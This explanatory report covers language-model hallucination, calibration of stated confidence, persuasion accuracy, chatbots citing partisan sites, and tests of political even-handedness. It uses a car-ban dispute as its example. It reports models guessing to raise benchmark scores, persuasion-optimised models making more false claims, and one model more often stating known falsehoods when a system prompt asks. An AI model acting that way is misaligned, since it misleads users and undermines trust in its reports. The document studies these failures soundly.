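Here $V$ is the set of valid statements, $E$ is the set of plausible false ones, and $\delta$ is a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pre-training tends to keep small. For birthdays the fraction is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday sorts right dates from wrong ones no better than chance. Its sorting error is one half, so nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

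The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives an estimate of how many similar facts are missing from it. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, and it also applies to a birdwatcher, who should expect to have missed many species if many of those seen were seen only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

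Arguments about contested questions often rely on specific facts, such as one town's shop takings, the sample size of a study or a councillor's remark in 2019. The general case against a car ban appears often in the training text, but a particular figure may appear once or never. A model could therefore be good at giving people's reasons and much worse at giving evidence for them.

The result applies only to base models, and not to one that says "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. It also assumes that the training text is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, which this work extends, a fact is anything the source documents could contain, whether or not it is true. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth about exhaust fumes hasn't hallucinated. Kalai and colleagues treat copied errors as a separate cause of false statements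 and note that post-training removes some common misconceptions. Copied errors probably matter more than usual on contested questions, because people on each side repeat their own false claims.

### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores 0. If wrong answers were penalized one point, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

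Kalai and colleagues propose that each test state a confidence threshold $t$ and take away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, then

$$\text{average score} = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero, the score for "I don't know", only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty of 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
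|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Of ten popular benchmarks that the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit, so guessing raises test scores. The review doesn't show how much of the guessing in ordinary conversations comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Developers have some control over how often their models guess, because models tested on the same benchmarks guess at very different rates.

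### How often do leading models guess?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from more than 40 fields. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In 2026, CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, reported rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 86% for GPT-5.5.

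The last figure, 86%, covers only the questions that GPT-5.5 didn't answer correctly. The model answered 57% of all the questions correctly, the highest score recorded until then, according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. Of the remaining 43 in every 100, it answered about 37 wrongly and declined about 6.

The companies have since replaced all three models, and the trade-off between knowing more and guessing more has continued. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says that the model declines factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it has no documents to consult. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. But Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

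These rates don't transfer directly to arguments. AA-Omniscience is meant to be hard, so a model will make fewer mistakes on everyday facts. But a case for a car ban may contain ten factual claims, while a test question needs only one. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, the case would have a 40% chance of containing at least one false claim.

### Questions that assume something false

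Suppose the resident asks, "Why did shop takings rise in Eastmere after it closed its streets to cars?" Eastmere doesn't exist, so a good answer would reject the premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, an August 2026 audit by Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, tested a small Apple model with 110 questions like this. The model has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's own device. It made up an answer to 69.1% of the questions. On 150 similar questions that did have answers, it declined to answer only 0.7%.

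The audit of Apple's small model is weak evidence about the much larger models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Even among small models, Apple's did unusually badly. Gemma 3 4B made up answers to 26.4% of the same questions, Llama 3.2 3B to 12.7% and Ministral 3B to 7.3%. The grading may also have been a little harsh, because the grading program looked for set phrases that decline a question or challenge its premise, and it could have missed a challenge that was worded unusually.

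Pandey and colleagues got much better results by asking the model the same question several times and withholding the answer when its replies disagreed. This cut confident confabulation from 75% to 3% and raised accuracy among the remaining answers from 43% to 83%. The method takes more computing and gives fewer answers. It works because guesses tend to change, as the three dates for Kalai's birthday did, so it can't catch a false claim that the model makes every time.

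Some errors persist however the user words the question. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reworded questions that models had got wrong, without adding hints. Sometimes a new wording brought out the right answer, which means the model had the information but hadn't used it. People make similar mistakes, as when many answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah's. Existing remedies worked far better on the errors that rewording corrected than on those it didn't, which were the hardest to fix even with outside information.

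### Asking for the best case

Like the question about Eastmere, a request for the strongest evidence that a car ban helps shops presupposes that such evidence exists. If the only good studies found no effect, an honest answer would say so. But the user has asked for an argument, and a paragraph with three statistics looks more helpful than an admission that the evidence is thin. It is safer to ask whether there is good evidence before asking for the argument.

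A business that deploys a model can also pressure it to state falsehoods. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to say something it knows is false and it judges the harm to be low.

The largest study of facts in generated arguments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), is about persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after a conversation, averaging about nine minutes, in which the model tried to persuade them of it. The researchers then used GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from those conversations on a scale of 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated at 0.84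 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. That is a fairly good result for models told to persuade, but accuracy fell in the settings that persuaded best. The researchers tested eight prompting strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most effective one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive, but it also made the claims of the most persuasive models less accurate.

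| Model | Accurate claims, other prompts | Accurate claims, facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

The prompt called for plenty of high-quality evidence, not invented claims. GPT-4o responded with more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. It may have run out of well-known facts and moved on to ones it recalls less reliably.

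Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy also fell when they optimised for persuasion in other ways. They trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would change a participant's mind most. With open models, choosing replies this way raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of settings, models made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

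The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the number of false claims had no detectable effect on persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training open models to imitate successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness about the same. So a developer could probably make a model both persuasive and accurate, but one who optimised only for persuasion would tend to get more errors.

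Quantity still gave newer models an advantage over expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, who had prepared the issues in advance, and found that the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Someone who receives 300 words of evidence every few seconds has little chance to check it.

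The accuracy figures from 2025 combine arguments for every position, so they don't show whether errors fall evenly across the sides. Errors are likely to be more common on the side with less published evidence, because a model that writes equally long cases for both sides has to rely more on obscure or invented facts for that one. An answer could look balanced and still cite real studies for a ban and invented ones against it. The figures also don't distinguish an invented study from a real one cited with the wrong percentage. The difference matters because a reader can look up the real study and correct the percentage, but can't find the invented one.

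### Partisan sources in election answers

Chatbots that search the web can take their facts from a page instead of from their training, but that page may be published by one side of the dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the 2026 US midterm elections. Its analysts published the results in POLITICO on 25 September as *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*. "Pink slime" means partisan sites that look like local newspapers.

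Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a test in which analysts asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and collected 168 answers. Of these, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named no source in their text except a partisan site.

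The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. If each chatbot gave the same number of answers, those rates represent 17 and 7 answers out of 24, and the differences among the other five chatbots mean little. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. This gap may be due less to the chatbots' politics than to the progressive networks publishing much more often during the period. Because the questions involved twelve chosen sites, the overall figure of 48.2% is probably higher than for election questions in general.

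NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Nobody appears to have replicated the audit exactly, but a separate test by the US broadcaster NPR found a similar problem. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT drew on a network of sites posing as local news when it answered questions about races for the House of Representatives. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), at least one article from the network appeared in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected.

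NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, described his published plan as the most detailed, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a site that had published 16 stories, all about McCann. Even if every fact about his plan were true, the answer would still be misleading, because it presented the comparison between candidates as a finding when it depended partly on which candidate had a website devoted to him.

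### How far do search and citations help?

Search should help most with the obscure facts that models are likely to invent, but these are also the facts on which models are least able to recognise a bad source. Jeripity Venkata has shown models documents that contradict what they learned in training. The models tended to keep their own answer when the subject was famous and to follow the document when the subject was obscure. In a 2026 follow-up, *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described Tsutomu Seki as a Japanese astronomer who helped to discover a comet, then partly accepted a document that called him a politician. It rejected the same claim when instructed to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

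A dispute over one city's streets is obscure in this sense, so a single confident web page could strongly influence the answer. Gadget Review's *Google’s AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* describes a journalist who claimed in a blog post to be a world-champion competitive hot-dog eater. Google's AI search features were repeating the claim within 24 hours.

Giving chatbots web search hasn't reliably made them more accurate about the news. TIME reported in 2025 that ten leading models tested by NewsGuard had become more likely to make false claims about specific news topics over the year in which chatbots gained search. Gadget Review reports that the rate rose from 18% to 35%. Search may not be the whole cause, because the models also changed in other ways that year, and NewsGuard chose topics on which false stories were already circulating.

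Companies can influence which sources their systems use. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT used. Chatbots can also differ widely in accuracy on ordinary factual questions. *AI answers are a new vector for election disinformation* cites a test of 75 questions about the 2026 Scottish election, in which 44.4% of responses were at least partly wrong on average. The error rate was 46.2% for ChatGPT and about 9% for Grok.

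A citation gives the reader something to check, unlike a bare statistic. She can open the link, see whether the page contains the claim and look for the original study. Finding out who publishes the page may be harder. NPR's reporters tried and failed to find the operators of the Kalamazoo Beacon and its sister sites.

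## Does a model's confidence match its accuracy, and can readers tell?

Readers can't check every claim in a generated answer, and how sure the model sounds is an obvious guide to which ones to trust. In the car-ban example, the chatbot wrote that a ban "will certainly reduce traffic in the surrounding streets", although the evidence was thin. Such wording helps readers only if the model is right more often when it sounds sure than when it sounds doubtful.

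A model's confidence can mean three different things:

- Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is, such as 90%.
- Conveyed confidence is how sure its wording sounds, as with "certainly" or "perhaps".
- Internal confidence is an estimate that researchers make from the model's token probabilities, from its internal activity, or from how often it repeats an answer when asked again.

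Suppose the resident asks a model ten times whether a ban would reduce traffic nearby. Six replies say it would and four say it wouldn't, but all ten include the word "certainly" and a stated confidence of 90%. The model's internal confidence, judged by its repeated answers, is about 60%. The wording, the stated confidence and the internal confidence may all differ from how often the model is right about such questions.

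### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, then compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The first group is off by 0.20 and the second by 0. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

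A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. This model got 130 of 200 answers right, or 65%. If it had attached 65% confidence to every answer, its ECE would be 0, but readers couldn't have used its confidence to choose between answers. Researchers therefore also report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means that wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. The model's actual AUC is only about 0.55.

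Developers rarely publish calibration measures, which show how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found none in the reports that accompanied major models after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4's report did include calibration curves. Most of the detailed evidence therefore concerns small open models, whose workings outsiders can inspect.

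### When stated confidence points the wrong way

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) found that four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. They gave the models questions that have answers and questions that don't, such as ones about an invented syndrome, and asked how confident the models were. The AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by reported confidence was between 0.28 and 0.36, where 0.5 is chance. The models reported the most confidence on plausible inventions.

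The scoring may explain part of this reversal. In Mason and Anand's main test, declining to answer an unanswerable question could count as a success. If the same rule applied to the confidence figures, a model that declined and then reported low confidence would be scored as correct with low confidence, which would lower the AUC. The pattern may not extend to other models or other ways of asking.

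Token probabilities gave a better signal. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. It separated good answers from bad ones with an AUC of 0.757. Mason and Anand also simulated a checker who has time to verify 30% of the answers and withholds any they find to be fabricated. Without checking, 75.8% of the answers were acceptable. Using entropy to decide which answers to check raised this to 90.2%. Using answer length raised it to 87.6%, because fabrications tended to be wordy.

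For citations, though, invented references had lower entropy than real ones. This is because a model can use any common surname in an invented reference such as "Smith et al., 2024", while a real reference requires particular details that the model may have learned only partly. Arguments on contested questions often rest on studies, so an entropy check could accept a made-up study and flag a real one. Looking the reference up in a database works better.

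### Internal signals that don't reach the answer

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, looked inside five small models and model variants for information about errors. They wrote 500 multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a mistake in an earlier step. For example, a problem might be to work out how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8, then how many each of four people receives. In the altered version, the first answer already appears in the conversation as 97 instead of 96.

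The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise the altered conversations. Its AUC was above 0.98 on every model, even though the standard models never expressed doubt in their answers. When the researchers required a confidence score, the models almost always gave one at either end of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both ends.

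The probe detected a problem in the conversation, but this doesn't show that the models knew their answers were wrong and didn't say so. A model can detect a bad number and still recover from it. When the researchers used the same probe to predict whether the planted mistake would spoil the final answer, its AUC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than guessing. The probe also learned from labelled examples, so its success shows that the information is present in the model, but not whether the model uses it.

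In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce its confidence score. Two models with 3 billion parameters answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. In cases where a model was confidently wrong, the researchers replaced its answer in the conversation with the correct one. The model often gave the correct answer a lower score than it had given its own wrong one. By comparing the model's activity in the two versions, the researchers traced the inflated scores to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They found largely the same components across three collections of questions.

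Adjusting ten of those components while the model rated itself cut the ECE on one collection from 0.49 to 0.11 in Alibaba's Qwen model and from 0.57 to 0.02 in Meta's Llama model. However, a model can also reach a low ECE by giving nearly every answer the same modest score. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, also improves when a model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and lower is better. Llama's best Brier score, 0.146, came at a setting where the ECE was 0.063. At the setting with the lowest ECE, the Brier score was 0.161, so the stronger adjustment had probably made the confidence scores less informative.

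Components can also inflate a model's confidence in the answer itself. In *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this confidence as the probability that a model gives to its chosen option in a multiple-choice test. They switched off a handful of attention heads linked to confident errors, which improved calibration on five tests without lowering accuracy. Together, the two projects make it likely that overconfidence has specific causes inside these models that developers could correct. Neither project shows whether the same corrections would work in an open-ended answer about a car ban, where the model has no options to choose from and isn't asked for a confidence score.

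### Reasoning models that sound more doubtful

The steps that reasoning models write out often include remarks such as "wait, let me check that". A reader might take such a remark as a sign of real doubt. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the doubt in the wording matches the doubt inside the model. For each step of the reasoning, they compared a decisiveness score $D$, which another model assigned to the wording, with an estimate $C$ of internal confidence:

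$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |D - C|$$

If a step reads "the answer must be 12", its decisiveness might be 0.95. If the model reaches a consistent result in five of ten fresh attempts at that step, its internal confidence is 0.5, and its faithfulness is 0.55. This measure doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so a model that sounds certain and has high internal confidence gets a high score even if it is wrong.

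To test the effect of training in reasoning, the researchers compared two ordinary models with versions that others had trained on long worked solutions in mathematics and science. The table gives averages for graduate-level questions, with internal confidence estimated from token probabilities and internal activity.

| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
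| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained to reason | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The trained versions sounded much less sure, but their internal confidence rose slightly. They had apparently learned a hesitant style along with the worked solutions. A hesitant tone may still help readers if the model is often wrong, but it doesn't tell them which steps are doubtful. A prompt telling the models that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty left faithfulness about the same, although it had worked on ordinary models.

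These figures depend on how one estimates internal confidence. Across whole solutions, the decisiveness of the wording had a correlation of 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated attempts. A model may not have a single level of internal confidence for its wording to match.

### Learning to predict accuracy

Developers can train a model to judge its own accuracy better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, the correlation between their estimates and their accuracy was 0.73, even on topics that were not in the training set. This comparison slightly overstates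 the improvement, because the researchers read the later estimates from the models' internal activity and not from their words.

The models' confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on questions further away it tracked consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one option. Suppose a model choosing among four options puts 97% on a wrong one and 1% on each of the others, including the right one. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. A confidence estimate that follows consistency will therefore be very high for this wrong answer.

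This partly explains why the other findings conflict. Internal signals mostly measure how settled a model is on an answer. Where a model is competent, its settled answers are usually right, so almost any of these signals will seem to predict accuracy. Where it has learned a mistake thoroughly, or can make something up fluently, the same signals fail or reverse. The studies also test signals on different tasks, such as spotting an unanswerable question, spotting a planted error or predicting a wrong final answer, and a signal that is excellent at one of these tasks can be useless at another. Stated confidence differs from internal signals because it is text the model generates, which post-training shapes along with the rest of the output.

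Language models probably make many errors consistently on contested questions. For example, a model trained on many texts that falsely claim a car ban keeps ambulances out may repeat that claim every time, so asking it again wouldn't expose the error.

Reinforcement learning offers a more direct way to teach honest confidence. According to Hu and colleagues, the all-or-nothing rewards that encourage guessing also make calibration worse. A developer can instead ask for a confidence $c$ with each answer and subtract a Brier penalty:

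$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model's real chance of being right is $p$, its average reward is

$$p - p(1-c)^2 - (1-p)c^2$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, $c$, equals its chance of being right, $p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.36 on average if it reports 60% and only 0.20 if it reports 100%. With honest reporting, the average reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

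Training can also target the wording, so that "I'm confident that" and "I think maybe" correspond to different rates of being right. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning of this kind reduces overconfidence in long answers but doesn't eliminate it. A model trained to answer "I don't know" may also start giving that answer to questions it could answer correctly. All of these methods need training questions with known answers, and the results from Yax and colleagues suggest that what a model learns about its accuracy on those questions may not carry over to a dispute about one city's streets.

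### What readers make of it

A well-calibrated model is little use if readers misjudge how sure it is. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). Participants read models' answers with explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence using two measures. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in an answer and the model's. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model could tell right answers from wrong ones.

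People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. This is a problem if wordy answers are more likely to be fabrications, as they were in Mason and Anand's test. It also matters for contested questions, where a model can write several fluent paragraphs for any side.

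Wording can narrow the gaps. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their language reflected the model's internal confidence, people's judgements moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Expressions of doubt can therefore help readers, provided that they reflect the model's confidence. The hesitant remarks of the reasoning models in Gani and colleagues' study would be much less useful to them.

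Steyvers and colleagues tested models that developers have since replaced, on questions with known answers. In a dispute over values, hedges are harder to interpret. When a model writes that a ban "may be unfair to disabled people", "may" could mean that nobody has counted how many disabled residents could reach the centre, that people disagree about what fairness requires, or that the model has little information. A reader can't tell which. "The council hasn't published a figure" or "residents disagree about this" would be more informative than "may".

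Raters may also discourage expressions of doubt. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred confident, direct answers and found hedged ones evasive. If developers train a model on such preferences, it will tend to sound confident whether or not it has good grounds to. Hu and colleagues argue that a system doesn't have to show users its uncertainty. It could instead use a low internal confidence estimate to trigger a web search or a clarifying question, although this works only if the estimate is reliable.

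Careful reading doesn't remove the problem either. Mason and Anand give the example of a question about what a Dr Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about cell decay. The right answer depends on whether the study exists, and a reader who sees a plausible summary but has no time to look for the study can't tell whether it does. Mason and Anand prove formally that nobody who sees only the text can reliably tell a true statement from an invention that looks the same and takes too much work to check. The proof covers the worst case, and many inventions are easy to check.

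### Forecasting

Models look much better calibrated when they forecast events. A forecaster has to give a probability, which can later be checked against the outcome, and the scoring rules discourage overconfidence. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If an event doesn't happen, the logarithmic penalty for having given it a 99% chance is nearly four times the penalty for having given it 70%.

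Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, which are programs built on language models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score against the professionals, where 0 is a tie and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
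| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The gap in summer 2026 was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), and neither was the improvement since spring. The change from 2025 was much larger. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The result depends on choosing good bots, because a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

A second comparison supports the same conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that leading models now do about as well as superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so newer models are being compared with human results that haven't been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest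 in the answer, but its objection is fair. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, where the professionals and the bots forecast the same season's questions.

These scores measure overall accuracy, which depends on both calibration and knowledge, so they don't measure calibration separately. Still, a badly overconfident team would be very unlikely to tie with professionals under a logarithmic scoring rule. The best current systems can evidently give sensible probabilities for uncertain events when they are built for that purpose and have to state a number, unlike the small models whose stated confidence was inversely related to their accuracy. This doesn't show that the same models choose words like "certainly" as carefully in an ordinary chat.

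### Disputes that no event will settle

A resident can use this ability by turning parts of the dispute into forecasting questions, such as "Will the council approve the ban by June?" and "Will shop takings in the centre fall by more than 10% in the first year?" The first will have an answer by June, and the second will have one after a year if somebody collects the figures. She could ask a model for a probability on each, and over many such questions anyone could check how well the probabilities match the outcomes.

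Some factual questions can't be scored this way. Answering "Would traffic have fallen anyway?" would require observing the same city without the ban, which nobody will do. Value questions such as "Is the ban fair?" can't be scored either, because no future event will settle them. Without an agreed outcome, there is no value for $z$ in the reward and no way to sort a model's value judgements into right and wrong.

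A percentage attached to such a judgement is therefore hard to interpret. If a model gives 60% confidence that the city should ban cars, the figure could reflect doubt about the effects of a ban, the share of people who favour one, or the mix of opinions in its training text. Setting out the facts and values that would lead someone to each conclusion is more useful.

### Four kinds of miscalibration

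Hu and colleagues propose a wider definition of calibration that covers opinions as well as facts. They treat many familiar failures as mismatches between the distribution a model produces and the one it should produce. They distinguish four kinds of mismatch, which the car ban example can illustrate.

| Kind | What fails to match | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | The model's choices and the probabilities a user specified | Told to favour the ban in 70% of its replies, it does so in 98% |
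| Semantic | Confidence in a claim and whether the claim is true | It is certain that traffic will fall, but the evidence is thin |
| Distributional | The spread of answers and the range of valid ones | It keeps giving two of the residents' six viewpoints |
| Metacognitive | The model's estimate of its own ability and its performance | It describes last week's council vote without searching for the result |

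Hu and colleagues consider the objection that these problems have separate causes and separate remedies, such as web search for invented facts and more random sampling for narrow answers. They reply that these remedies don't fix the underlying problem. Search supplies facts without teaching the model which of its own beliefs are unreliable, and random sampling varies the answers even when a question has only one right answer. They also doubt that greater capability alone will solve the problem, citing research in which models with 70 billion parameters were no better calibrated than much smaller ones.

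There is some evidence that overconfidence and reduced variety in models' answers have a common cause. Hu and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after pre-training and become less so in post-training, the same stage that makes their answers more alike. Post-training can produce both effects by making likely answers even more likely. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 70% probability and another 30%. If raters like both equally, and training squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%, the favoured answer rises to about 84%. The model is then overconfident on factual questions where the favoured answer is right 70% of the time, and it under-represents the less common answer when the two are opinions.

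But this mechanism acts on token probabilities, and much of the problem with stated confidence arises elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues could lower a model's confidence scores by adjusting a few components after it had answered, which wouldn't have added any viewpoints to the answer. Hu and colleagues are also not quite consistent about causes. They describe their account as diagnostic, not causal, but call a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty the "root" that developers should target. GPT-4o described probability splits almost perfectly but couldn't follow them, which suggests that at least some of the failure comes from turning information into output rather than from lacking the information.

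The account is most useful as a reminder to test for more than one kind of mismatch. A developer who measures only ECE would miss an answer that leaves out the shopkeepers, while measuring only coverage would miss one that supports all six viewpoints with confident falsehoods.

It also obscures a difference between facts and opinions. For a claim about traffic, the target distribution depends on how often such claims turn out to be true, which the developer doesn't choose. For opinions, someone has to choose whether the target is the views of this city's residents or the whole country's, and whether to weight each view by how many people hold it or give every view equal space. A model that matched national opinion perfectly could be badly miscalibrated for the city, and no measurement could show which of the two it ought to match.

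## When is an answer that gives both sides balanced?

An answer about the car ban can describe all six of the residents' viewpoints accurately and still favour one side. Measuring that slant first requires deciding what a balanced answer would look like. Developers and researchers have tried four standards: treating opposed requests alike, avoiding particular kinds of slant, winning equal approval from both sides, and influencing people as a fair public debate would.

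The choice matters to people who consult a model before they vote. About 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on the day of the 2026 US midterm elections, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people who asked about the elections wanted information, such as where a candidate stood on an issue. People who asked about judicial races and ballot measures, which get less publicity, were much more likely to want help deciding.

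### Treating opposed requests alike

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of symmetry called Paired Prompts. A model receives two requests on the same topic from opposing political sides, such as one favouring Democratic healthcare policy and one favouring Republican healthcare policy. A second model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair scores poorly if one side gets three detailed paragraphs and the other gets a few bullet points.

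Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded all the answers, including its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change the results.

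A high score doesn't mean that either answer in a pair gives both sides. Only 35% of Sonnet 4.5's answers acknowledged an opposing view, and a model could score 100% by writing two equally one-sided essays, which is good behaviour when users ask for one-sided essays. But a resident who asks "Should a city ban cars from its centre?" reads a single answer, and she can infer little about its balance from how evenly the model treats paired requests.

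Scores for later Claude models have stayed high. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October it reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, couldn't find how many pairs or which grader Anthropic used for the 99% figure, so it tested Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on 36 pairs of its own. A judge from outside Anthropic rated the two models even-handed on 34 to 36 pairs. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of about 92%, so the test is too small to confirm or refute Anthropic's figure. The site found stronger signs of uneven answers in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

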